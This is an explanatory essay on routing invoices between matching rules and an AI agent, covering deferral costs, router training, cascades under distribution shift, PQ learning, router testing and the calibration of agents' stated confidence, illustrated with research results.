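The firm should hold the bankrupt supplier's invoice. If it has no safe stop, it should leave that invoice to the rules, because the agent is only two percentage points better and calling it is worthwhile only for a gain of more than four. It should send the agent the Portuguese invoice, although it is exactly as hard for the rules as the bankrupt supplier's, and the invoice billed by the pallet, even though the rules would get that one right 92% of the time. A router that ranked invoices by difficulty would wrongly send the bankrupt supplier's invoice before the one billed by the pallet.

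Having a safe stop also limits how high the agent's own error rate can be before holding an invoice becomes cheaper than sending it. At these prices, the limit is 6%. The earlier limit of 10% was looser because it left out the price of the call. The agent's average error rate on hard invoices, 15%, is well above the limit, but the group of 3,000 invoices with a 5% error rate would just pass. Those would cost £4.50 each to send and £5 to hold.

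Some routing mistakes cost much more than others. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that when a router departs from the best rule, the loss is proportional to how far the case was from the dividing line. Wrongly sending the bankrupt supplier's invoice wastes £1, while wrongly keeping the Portuguese one wastes £19. So it makes sense to judge a router by the total cost of its mistakes rather than their number.

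The same reasoning applies to firms that would rather cap the number of calls than put a price on each one. The router ranks cases by how much the agent is expected to improve on the rules, then sends them, starting with the largest expected gain, until it reaches the cap. If it instead sent a case with a smaller expected gain than one it kept, swapping the two would improve the result without adding a call.

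### When low confidence is enough

Many cascades pass a case on whenever the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. This method is simple, needs no data about the recipient and often works well. Jitkrittum and colleagues explained why by showing that routing by confidence is as good as the best rule if it ranks cases in the same order as the expected gain would.

In the simplest case, the agent is equally reliable on every kind of invoice. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and calling it is worthwhile only if that raises the chance of a correct result by more than four percentage points. The firm should then send every invoice on which the rules are less than 91% likely to be right. Because the agent's error rate is the same for every kind of invoice, it doesn't affect which invoices should go first, so the router can choose using only the rules' confidence.

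Routing by the first model's confidence can work poorly if the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a small first model on every category, and a larger second model on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the second model was trained on all the pictures, routing by the first model's confidence did about as well as comparing the confidence of both. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of the other pictures, routing by the first model's confidence did clearly worse, because it sent the dog specialist pictures that weren't of dogs. An agent that is excellent at reading correspondence but poor at internal stock codes would be a specialist in the same sense.

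Noisy labels cause a different problem. The researchers took CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of them. Both models were then little better than chance on those categories. The first model's confidence was low there, so the router kept sending those images to the second model, which was no more accurate. At the wholesaler, this could happen with a type of invoice that clerks have always settled inconsistently, because the agent can't learn the right answer from their records.

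The last condition is distribution shift, where the cases a model handles in use differ from those it was trained on. The researchers trained both models on a version of CIFAR-100 with 500 images in some categories and 50 in the rest, then tested them on equal numbers from each. The larger model did better on the scarce categories, but the smaller model's confidence didn't reflect this advantage well. Routing by confidence fell further behind as the number of scarce categories grew.

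The researchers created each condition on purpose, so these experiments are good evidence that the failures can happen, but not of how often they happen in practice. The shift was also mild, changing only how common each category was. Jitkrittum and colleagues left out-of-distribution cases to future work, so the wholesaler can't use the result to predict what will happen with an invoice unlike any it has seen.

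### Training a router on paired outcomes

Comparing both models' confidence solved the dog problem, but it meant running the second model on every picture, which a router is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the first model's output alone whether the second would do better. This network beat routing by confidence under all three conditions. In the dog experiment, it helped most when only a small share of the pictures could be sent on.

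The wholesaler could train its own router in much the same way:

1. Collect past invoices for which the right outcome is known.
2. Run both the rules and the agent on every one of them.
3. Label each invoice +1 if only the agent was right, −1 if only the rules were right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong.
4. Train a small model to predict the label from information available before the agent runs, such as the supplier, the language and which fields failed to match.
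5. Send an invoice when the predicted value is greater than the price of a call, as a fraction of the cost of an error.

The firm can't use its ordinary records for this, because they contain only the answer of whichever system handled each invoice. A random sample would contain few useful examples. With the error rates used so far, the agent would correct the rules on about 22 invoices in 1,000 and replace a right answer with a wrong one on about 14. The firm should probably include extra hard invoices in the sample, then weight the results to reflect its normal mix.

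With so few examples, a trained router can easily learn patterns that don't hold for new cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues saw this happen when the second model had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, which made its strengths harder to predict. The router did well on its training data but not on new pictures, even though it was a tiny network. If the agent's errors can't be predicted from the router's inputs, a trained router will do no better than routing by confidence. The wholesaler should therefore compare any trained router with a simple confidence threshold, using invoices that neither was fitted to.

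Another difficulty is that few invoices should go to the agent. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* that trained routers tend to send too many cases to whichever expert is best on most of them, and too few to experts that are rarely needed. In one image test with three artificial experts, the rarest was meant to cover 10% of the cases, but a standard router sent it 0.04%. Their method, which requires stronger evidence before it picks a dominant expert, sent the rarest one 10.07%. The error rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.7% in that test, but it fell from 4.7% to 2.5% in a similar test on photographs of house numbers.

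So far the rules and the agent have been fixed, and only the router has been trained. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) call this the two-stage version of learning to defer. The single-stage version trains the first model and the router together. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this helps, in which a simple model faces two groups of cases and an expert is perfect on the larger group. If the model is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the router, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one better. The wholesaler can't retrain a commercial agent, but it can decide which rules to write. If the agent handles mergers well, the programmers' time is better spent writing rules for the smeared faxes.

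### Rescues and harms

*Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a case a rescue if the first model was wrong and the second is right, and a harm if the first was right and the second is wrong. In all other cases, using the second model makes no difference to accuracy. The 450 errors at the start of this section are harms, and they come with 1,700 rescues. If the firm sent the routine invoices too, it would add about 470 rescues and about 945 harms.

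The researchers tested two language models of the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science and everyday situations. The small model got 61.8% right and the larger one 68.9%. Rescues made up 12.4% of the questions and harms 5.3%, which accounts for the difference:

$$61.8 + 12.4 - 5.3 = 68.9$$

A perfect router would send only the rescues, the questions that the larger model gets right and the smaller one gets wrong. It would get 74.2% of all questions right, well above the larger model's own score, while calling that model on about one question in eight.

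Predicting the small model's errors is an inefficient way to choose which questions to send, because the larger model gets many of the same questions wrong. The small model was wrong on 38.2% of the questions, and the larger one could correct only 12.4 points of that. Both models were wrong on the remaining 25.8% of questions. A router that predicted the small model's errors perfectly would also reach 74.2%, but it would need about three times as many calls as one that sent only the questions the larger model could correct.

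Real routers were a long way from perfect. Wang, Li and colleagues trained one to predict rescues and harms separately and rank the questions by the difference. They compared it with simpler routers that sent the same number of questions:

| How the router chose | Accuracy, a quarter sent | Accuracy, half sent |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% | 65.4% |
| Low confidence | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Predicted error of the small model | 66.1% | 68.1% |
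| Predicted rescues minus harms | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Sending the best half of the questions gave 69.4% accuracy, half a point better than sending all of them. That lead is only about 13 of roughly 2,580 test questions, so it could easily be chance. The paper's breakdown of rescues per call also doesn't match its totals, which is another reason for caution. The four methods rank as the theory predicts, and the gaps between them are larger than half a point.

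Sending half the questions to the larger model didn't save time either. The small model took 12.8 milliseconds per question and the larger one 19.6. Because the small model runs first on every question, the cascade averaged 22.6 milliseconds, more than the larger model alone. By these timings, the cascade is faster only if it sends on less than about 35% of the questions. The wholesaler doesn't have this problem, because its rules take almost no time to run.

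Predicting rescues and harms separately lets a firm give them different weights. If the rules mostly err by rejecting genuine invoices, and the agent sometimes pays false ones, a harm does more damage than a rescue prevents. The firm can multiply the predicted chance of a harm by, say, three before subtracting it from the predicted chance of a rescue.

### Support tickets, emotions and translations

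Three other studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on the recipient.

In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) passed cases from a small open model to Jev, the decision model whose confident errors language models often repeated in the rubric-judging test. The cases were computer-generated support tickets and emails, with questions such as which department should handle a ticket or whether an email was a phishing attempt. Passing on the small model's least confident answers worked better than passing on the same number at random. For the phishing emails, sending the least confident third closed half the gap in accuracy between the two models, while sending a random third would close a third of it on average.

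This is probably because Jev was nearly perfect on several of the questions, so there were few harms and the small model's confidence was a good enough guide. Jev was less reliable at prioritizing tickets, which required combining several conditions, so confidence might work less well there.

The savings were smaller than they looked because each request contained several questions, and the uncertain answers were spread across nearly all the requests. Almost every request still needed a call to Jev, and a call with one question cost over 40% as much as a full one. A firm that sends single fields of an invoice to its agent could have the same problem, so it should estimate the savings from routing by counting calls rather than answers.

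In *When to Call an LLM*, Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026) found that a language model was often worse at recognizing emotion than an ensemble of decision-tree classifiers, which takes little compute to run. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, which was small and already old by then. Both systems labeled the emotion in each turn of a conversation and were scored by weighted F1, which balances missed labels against false ones and has a maximum of 1. On a set of acted dialogues, the ensemble scored 0.595 and the language model 0.536.

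The language model did better early in a conversation, scoring 0.633 against 0.537 when there were fewer than five earlier turns. When there were fifteen or more, it did worse, scoring 0.518 against 0.598. On this data, sending long conversations to the language model would have made the results worse, though a designer might well do so on the assumption that long conversations are complicated.

Even so, sending the language model the turns on which the ensemble was least confident scored 0.620, better than either system alone. The system that receives the cases can be worse on average and still do better where the conventional system is unsure. On television dialogue, the ensemble almost never recognised fear or disgust, scoring 0.033 on those turns compared with the language model's 0.533. If the conventional system rarely gives a particular answer, even when that answer is correct, that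 is a good sign that another system should handle those cases.

Udayagiri and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the test data, so the reported gains are probably a little too high. This is a minor problem, because when they simulated choosing the threshold from only 200 labelled turns, the score fell by just 0.3 to 0.6 points out of 100 on average. The more important limitation is that the benefit became mixed when they replaced the ensemble with a stronger classifier, so a firm that improves its rules should check whether its router still helps.

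*RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied translation between English and Chinese and between English and Russian. A small model translated most sentences, and a model about thirteen times larger could take 30%. An automatic metric scored each translation from 0 to 100 against a human translation. The researchers trained one router to predict how much the larger model would improve the score, and another to predict how good the small model's translation would be.

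The sentences chosen by predicted improvement gained 12.13 points on average, against 11.77 for those chosen by predicted quality and 5.83 for a random choice. Improvement is the theoretically correct target, but its advantage over quality was small. With perfect knowledge the gap would have been larger, at 19.48 points against 16.73. In this test, then, difficulty was a reasonable stand-in for improvement, and prediction errors reduced both routers' gains far more than the choice of target did.

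Neither kind of prediction did much to prevent severe losses, which Luo and colleagues defined as a drop of five points or more. These occurred on 8.19% of the sentences that the improvement router sent, slightly more than the 7.10% for random choice. In one headline, the small model left the abbreviation "WA" unchanged, while the larger one wrongly expanded it to Western Australia. The larger model made this mistake because it had learned what the letters could stand for. An agent could likewise wrongly expand a supplier's abbreviated name, where the rules would have found no match.

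Adding a check based on the small model's predicted quality left the rate of severe losses at 8.19%. Producing the small model's translation first and then scoring it cut the rate to 5.69% and raised the average gain to 16.73 points. This gain is identical to the one for perfect knowledge of the small model's quality, so the check probably used the human translations. A working system wouldn't have those, so a real check would probably achieve less. The wholesaler can still copy the order of the steps, because its rules need little enough computation to run on every invoice before the router decides.

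## Checking that the router recognises unfamiliar cases

The wholesaler's split results in only 1,225 errors a year if the router is perfect. A real router misses some hard invoices and flags some routine ones as hard.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the router catches 80% of the 5,000 hard invoices and sends on 2% of the 95,000 routine ones. If the rules and the agent are as accurate as before, the year's figures change as follows:

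| | Perfect router | Realistic router |
|---|---|---|
| Hard invoices left with the rules | 0 | 1,000 |
| Routine invoices sent to the agent | 0 | 1,900 |
| Errors by the rules | 475 | 866 |
| Errors by the agent | 750 | 619 |
| Total errors | 1,225 | 1,485 |
| Agent's error rate on routed cases | 15% | 10.5% |

The firm makes 260 more errors, yet the agent's record improves because it handles 1,000 fewer hard invoices and 1,900 more easy ones. Among the invoices that never reached the agent, the error rate rises from 0.5% to 0.92%. The firm may not notice, since few suppliers report overpayments.

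Nearly all the extra errors come from misses. A missed invoice adds 0.25 errors on average, because the rules get 40% of hard invoices wrong and the agent gets 15% wrong. A false alarm adds only 0.005. The difference is smaller in money terms. At £50 an error and £2 a call, a miss costs £10.50 after subtracting the call it saves, and a false alarm costs £2.25, mostly for the call.

If an error on a hard invoice costs ten times as much as one on a routine invoice, as in the earlier weighting, the system's weighted cost is now 10,485. Sending every invoice to the agent would cost 8,450, excluding the price of the calls. The router would have to catch about 96% of the hard invoices for the split to cost less.

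These figures also assume that the missed invoices are no harder for the rules than the ones the router catches. That is probably optimistic, because a router tends to miss invoices that look ordinary, and the rules are likely to process those without flagging a problem. If the rules got 70% of the missed invoices wrong instead of 40%, the total would be about 1,785 errors, more than the agent would make alone.

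### Four signals and an invoice that passes them all

Suppose a supplier starts packing 20 glasses to a crate instead of 24 and mentions it only in an email. It then sends an invoice for 40 crates at the old price. The order was for 40 crates and the warehouse signed for 40, so the invoice passes the rules and is paid in full. The agent might read the email and query the price, but only if the router sends it the invoice.

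The simplest signal is an explicit validity check, such as whether the date exists, the lines add up to the total, or the supplier is in the register. Programmers can read and test these checks, and each one reliably catches the fault it was written for. But nobody wrote a check for crate size, so an unusual size would pass them all.

A router can also use the conventional system's confidence. For matching rules, this might be a score for how closely the invoice agrees with the order. For a small model, it is usually the probability of its chosen answer. The glassware invoice gets a perfect score because the score comes from the same fields that led the rules to the wrong result.

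Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far a case is from the training data. A typical one turns each invoice into a list of numbers and finds its distance to the nearest past invoices. It would flag an invoice with a new layout, which is a false alarm if the rules can read that layout. The glassware invoice is almost identical to last month's, so its distance is close to zero and the detector would not flag it.

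The remaining signal is disagreement between models. The firm trains several on its records and forwards any invoice on which they disagree. But these models can also fail together. If every record dates from when a crate held 24 glasses, they will all agree on the wrong answer once the crate size changes.

Combining the signals helps when one catches what another misses. Here, all four fail because the relevant fact is in an email and the router only reads invoices. Flagging any supplier that has written since its last payment would help more than a better detector.

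### Confidence on degraded images

The first model's confidence often worked well as a routing signal in the earlier tests, but most of those tests used data much like the training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models, half of them built for satellite and aerial pictures, on images degraded with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under the middle level of cloud and 15% under the heaviest.

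On clean images, declining the least confident 10% of answers made the rest more accurate. That gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse. For a few models it fell slightly below zero, because the answers they declined were right more often than the ones they kept.

Some of this is arithmetic. If a model declines a tenth of its answers and all of those are wrong, its accuracy can rise from 84% to 93%, but only from 15% to 17%. However, Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far each model's ranking of its answers was from a perfect ranking, which largely corrects for differences in starting accuracy. The gap grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under the middle grade of cloud, so confidence did become a worse guide to which answers were right.

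The usual fixes didn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling adjusts all of a model's confidence scores using a single number, fitted here on clean images. At the middle level of cloud, the satellite models' average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging five versions of the final layer helped somewhat, but large errors remained. Lehmann and colleagues suggest distance-based detectors, but didn't test whether they would make declining effective again. The clouds were artificial and only the final layer of each model was trained for the task, so full retraining might give better results.

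A cascade adds another way to fail, because the second model has to classify the same degraded images. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) built a cascade from two small image classifiers in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*. The smaller model passed an image to the larger one whenever its confidence was below 0.7. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the larger model still classified 84% of mildly noisy images correctly, compared with 67% for the smaller one. But the router's score for choosing the right images to pass on fell by about half under noise, so the cascade made poor use of the larger model. On CIFAR-100, severe noise pushed both models below 10% accuracy, so no router could have helped.

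The exact size of the routing loss is doubtful. The paper reports that the cascade's accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images is 58% or less, which is lower than either model's accuracy under mild noise. A cascade could score that low only by systematically picking the wrong model.

The failure was harder to see when the images degraded gradually over 30 frames. The smaller model passed on fewer images, while the cascade's answers changed less from frame to frame than on clean data, which could be mistaken for stability. On CIFAR-10, the share of images passed on fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, and the cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. If the wholesaler's scanner slowly got dirtier, the same failure could appear as a lower bill for the agent. An unexplained fall in the routed share should therefore prompt a check.

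### Models that misapply the rule for deferring

Some firms use a small language model or decision model as the router and give it a list of options, with "other" for anything that should go elsewhere. This setup can fail even when the input is familiar and the model understands it.

In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave decision models fifteen regular categories and one fallback option, "other". In one version of each test, the correct category was on the regular list. In the other version, the instructions moved that category into the fallback, so the right answer was "other". One model, Intern, had correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate task. On those 329 questions, it was right 97.9% of the time when the correct category was on the regular list and 23.1% when the right answer was "other".

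The wording of the rule made a large difference, even between logically equivalent definitions. The 23.1% comes from instructions that defined the fallback as everything outside the regular list. Over all 500 questions, Intern correctly chose the fallback 22.6% of the time with that wording and 59.4% of the time when the instructions named each category that belonged there. Telling a model the correct category didn't always help. Another model, JevK5, was told the category and chose the fallback correctly 71.1% of the time with one wording but 14.8% with the other.

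Xie and colleagues also asked four models to apply the expected-gain rule for deferring. The prompt gave the estimated quality of a fast and a slow system and the extra cost of the slow one. Each question had two versions that differed only in the weight on that cost, which reversed the right answer. No model got both versions of any question right, and two models always chose the fast system. When the prompt included the final values and the models only had to compare them, two of the models got every pair right.

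These were open models with about four billion parameters, and some were worse than others. The best of them, Kev, passed all four versions of the test on about 80% of inputs in two of the three datasets. An easy improvement is to have the model name the category and let ordinary code look up where that category goes. With this arrangement, Intern handled 65.8% of the questions correctly in both versions, up from 21.0%. The wholesaler should likewise use a model to recognise merger letters, but put the rule that sends them to the agent in code.

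### A router that deferred more as the data shifted

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) reports a much better result from screening for glaucoma, an eye disease. A classifier trained only on retinal images from a Chinese collection diagnosed images from that collection, an Indian one and a Singaporean one. For each image, the router either kept the classifier's answer or passed the image to a human expert. It based this choice on the classifier's confidence, an out-of-distribution score, a measure of image quality and the anatomy of the optic nerve, including whether the anatomy suggested a different diagnosis from the classifier's.

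| Collection | Classifier alone | Share deferred | With router | Kept answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2% | 24.5% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Indian | 73.2% | 49.1% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Singaporean | 49.1% | 79.8% | 92.6% | 100% |
| All images | 75.5% | 43.7% | 96.0% | – |

(All columns except the share deferred give accuracy.)

The router deferred more cases as the classifier got worse, unlike the cascade that stopped deferring. On the Singaporean images, the classifier was no more accurate than chance overall, but the answers the router left to it were still accurate, though there were only 33 of them. Of the 171 Indian images left to the classifier, it got three wrong, and the paper's cost figures imply that all three were missed cases of glaucoma, which screening is supposed to catch.

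The classifier had seen only Chinese images, but Zhan trained the router on labelled images from all three collections, so the Indian and Singaporean images weren't new to the router. It wouldn't have that advantage in a new deployment. Many of the expert opinions were also synthetic. For the Singaporean images, Zhan reused expert opinions on similar images with the same true diagnosis, which probably overstates the experts' accuracy. The accuracy of the kept answers is more trustworthy, because it depends only on the classifier and the real diagnoses. Zhan also didn't test the router with individual signals removed, so it is unclear which ones helped.

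The result is a reason for the wholesaler to label a few hundred invoices from any large new group of suppliers and retrain the router on them, instead of relying on a detector that was not trained on invoices from that group.

### What PQ learning guarantees

All of these are experimental results, and a different kind of shift could give different ones. PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced, offers a guarantee for any shift in the cases, even one that an adversary chooses. $P$ is the distribution of the training cases and $Q$ the distribution of the new ones. The learner gets labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled cases from $Q$. It produces a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of cases that it is willing to classify. If $f(x)$ is the right answer on case $x$, then with high probability

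$$\Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \neq f(x)] + \Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] \le \varepsilon$$

In words, few new cases are both accepted and wrong, and the learner declines few cases of the old kind.

The method is a stricter version of the disagreement signal. After training $h$, the algorithm searches for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It declines the cases where the two rules disagree, then repeats the search until no such rule is left. Suppose all the old invoices were under £5,000 and paying each one was correct. "Pay everything" fits those records, and so does "pay anything under £8,000". The two rules disagree about a new invoice for £20,000, so the algorithm declines it.

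The proof relies on the true rule also fitting the old cases. If $h$ were still wrong on many accepted new cases, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would have found that disagreement.

This assumes that the right answer to a given case doesn't change, which rules out the glassware invoice, since the same paperwork deserved payment in full a month earlier. It also assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of limited complexity. The learner needs a batch of new cases to compare with the old ones, so it can't judge a single strange invoice when it arrives, but it could check each day's invoices together before the payments go out.

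Looking at new cases as a batch can reveal repetition that doesn't show in any single case. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten letters, found letters that it misread, and added thousands of near-identical copies of them to the test data. An earlier method that chose what to decline without looking at the new data got these copies wrong. A simple version of their own method, which learned to tell old data from new, could decline most of the copies while still accepting most ordinary letters. A fraudster who finds one false invoice that the rules will approve can also send it repeatedly, and each copy will look normal on its own.

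The drawback is that the learner can decline a very large number of cases. The share of new cases it declines is at most the share of old cases it declines plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 30% of the new invoices are of a kind the firm has never had and the rest are unchanged, the distance is 0.3. A learner that declines 1% of the old invoices may then decline up to 31% of the new ones. In the wholesaler's design, the declined invoices would go to the agent, whose answers the guarantee doesn't cover.

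The guaranteed error rates are also too loose for the wholesaler. Even for a very simple class of rule, such as a weighted score over nine invoice fields with a cut-off, the main theorem gives only weak guarantees from 100,000 labelled old invoices and 100,000 unlabelled new ones. At 95% confidence, at most about 20% of the new invoices are both accepted and wrong, and the learner declines at most about 10% of invoices like the old ones. Actual results would probably be far better, since the theorem covers the worst case, but the firm couldn't cite the theorem as evidence of a 1% error rate.

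Guarantees are weaker when the rules are imperfect. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 2% of both old and new cases, no method can guarantee that errors on new cases and rejections of old cases will both stay below 5%.

Computation is another obstacle. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, explain that without assumptions about the training data, a fast PQ learner would solve an old problem that most researchers think is intractable, even if it only handled weighted scores with a cut-off. They prove that accepting or rejecting the new data as a whole is no easier. The task does become easier if the learner can ask for the right answer to cases it chooses. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give faster algorithms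 for several more complicated classes of rule, but only when the training data follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, which invoices are unlikely to do.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps. Their system imitates an expert and stops as soon as policies that all fit the expert's past behaviour give different next actions. It needs records of the situations an expert encounters in the new setting, but not of the expert's actions there. The wholesaler might have such records if its clerks already handle the new invoices by hand.

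### A test procedure

A firm that wants to know how its router will treat unfamiliar invoices has to test it on some. The usual random split doesn't do this, because it puts invoices of every type in both the training and test data.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, show how much the split between training and test data can matter. They studied routers that send each request to whichever of several language models is least likely to give a harmful answer. Such routers are usually compared with the best single model, which evaluators sometimes choose using the test results. Choosing it this way lowered the single model's rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with random splits, but by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test used whole categories of request that were absent from training. The larger reduction was enough to make the router look worse than a single model.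 Against a single model chosen without the test results, the router's median advantage was zero, and in most comparisons it sent every request to that model.

The wholesaler should therefore hold out whole types of invoice. It could remove every invoice affected by a merger from the router's training data, set the threshold without them, and then count how many the router sends to the agent. It should repeat this for credit notes, foreign currencies and other types, and look at the worst result as well as the average. It could also blur ordinary scans to varying degrees and check whether the router sends more invoices to the agent as quality falls. Running both the rules and the agent on every test invoice would show whether a bad result comes from the router or from the agent. The firm should also compare the router with simpler policies, such as sending everything to the agent, and choose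 those policies before it looks at the test results.

The results should give the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. The router in the example puts 97.1% of invoices in the right place, but a router that never sent anything to the agent would still get 95% right. Their miss rates, 20% and 100%, show the difference much more clearly.

No test set will include every type of invoice that turns up later, so the firm also needs to audit a random sample of the invoices that the router leaves with the rules. If clerks check only the invoices with low confidence scores, they will miss hard invoices that the router misclassified because they looked ordinary. The clerks should settle each invoice without seeing the rules' result and record whether it was hard according to a written definition.

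Suppose the clerks audit 1,000 of the 94,100 invoices that the router left with the rules in a year, and find that 11 were hard. That scales up to about 1,035 missed invoices. The agent received 4,000 hard ones, so the estimated miss rate is 1,035 out of 5,035, or 21%, close to the true 20%. With a perfect router, the clerks would find no hard invoices in the sample. Counting the rules' errors instead would be less informative, because the clerks would expect to find about nine with this router and five with a perfect one, a difference that could easily be chance.

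The clerks should also note what the missed invoices have in common. If several come from the glassware supplier, the firm can send all of that supplier's invoices to the agent straight away and check past payments to the supplier.

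## Checking the agent's confidence on the cases it receives

After the router sends an invoice to the agent, the firm has to decide whether to act on the agent's answer. In the cheapest design so far, the agent decided the 3,000 hard invoices on which it errs 5% of the time, and the firm held the 2,000 on which it errs 30% of the time. The obvious way to tell the two groups apart is to ask the agent how sure it is.

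### Calibrated overall, overconfident on hard invoices

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. The most common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

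$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose the wholesaler tests its agent on all 100,000 invoices. The agent's error rates are the same as before, and it always states a confidence of either 99% or 92%.

| Stated confidence | All invoices | Right | Routine invoices | Right | Hard invoices | Right |
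|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90,000 | 99% | 87,000 | 99.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 92% | 10,000 | 92% | 8,000 | 97.5% | 2,000 | 70% |

Over all the invoices, the ECE is zero, so the vendor could truthfully call the agent perfectly calibrated. On the hard invoices, the gaps are 4 and 22 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.22, or 0.112. The agent is 96.2% confident on average on these invoices but right only 85% of the time.

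The bottom row shows how this happens. Routine invoices make up 80% of the answers in that row, so overall accuracy is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 70% = 92%. The agent is underconfident on the routine invoices and overconfident on the hard ones, and the two errors cancel. Because calibration holds for a particular mix of cases, it fails when the router removes the routine invoices and leaves only those on which the agent is overconfident.

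### Why confidence lags behind difficulty

The invented agent follows a pattern called the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have documented in people since the 1970s. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy in 11 language models released in 2024 and 2025. Over six sets of questions, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test and underconfident on science trivia, which was much easier for them.

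Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built a test called LifeEval. Given a person's sex and current age, the model predicts the age at which that person will die and states the chance that the prediction is within a given number of years. US life tables supply the true chance. With a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%, while with a margin of 20 years they were 80.5% and 92.0%.

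The simplest explanation, according to Michael and colleagues, is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it moves less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose a model is calibrated on average, with average accuracy $\bar{a}$, and its confidence moves only a fraction $b$ as far from that average as its accuracy does. On a group of cases with accuracy $a$, the gap is then

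$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = (1-b)(\bar{a} - a)$$

The model is overconfident on any group harder than average and underconfident on any group easier than average. On LifeEval, accuracy rose by 82.4 points and confidence by 46.3 from the hardest questions to the easiest, so $b$ was about 0.56.

This explanation doesn't depend on a wish to look good, so it can apply to software as well as to people. It also predicts overconfidence in the wholesaler's agent, because a router that works well sends it cases that are harder than average. Michael and colleagues think noise doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A model can also lack relevant information without any sign that it is missing. If the agent never sees the email about the new crate size, nothing in the glassware invoice gives it a reason to be less sure.

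### Sixteen agents on medical audits

LifeEval is an artificial task, but Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in work closer to the wholesaler's. In *READY or Not*, they tested 16 agent systems on 750 medical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, report that data were missing, or report that the case was medically ambiguous. It also had to state its confidence.

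| Agent's verdict | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| No | 65.7% | 89.1% |
| Data missing | 54.4% | 83.9% |
| Medically ambiguous | 33.6% | 79.7% |

Accuracy falls by 52 points from the first row to the last, but confidence falls by less than 10. When an agent calls a case ambiguous, it is wrong about two times in three, yet its stated confidence is still about 80%. These verdicts made up only 2% to 8% of each system's answers, so they would barely affect an ECE calculated over all the audits. But if a router sent on only ambiguous cases, the agent would handle nothing else.

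### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

An overconfident agent's stated confidence can still be useful for ranking cases. In the wholesaler's example, the agent is right on 95% of the hard invoices where it states 99% confidence, and on 70% of those where it states 92%. Both stated figures are too high, but the agent is right more often where it states the higher one.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the hard invoices, the agent scores about 0.74.

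Calibration doesn't measure how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent that was right on 85% of hard invoices and stated 85% confidence on every one would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence wouldn't help the firm choose which invoices to hold. If the same agent instead stated 99.9% when it was right and 99.8% when it was wrong, it would be badly calibrated, but the firm could catch every error by holding the invoices marked 99.8%.

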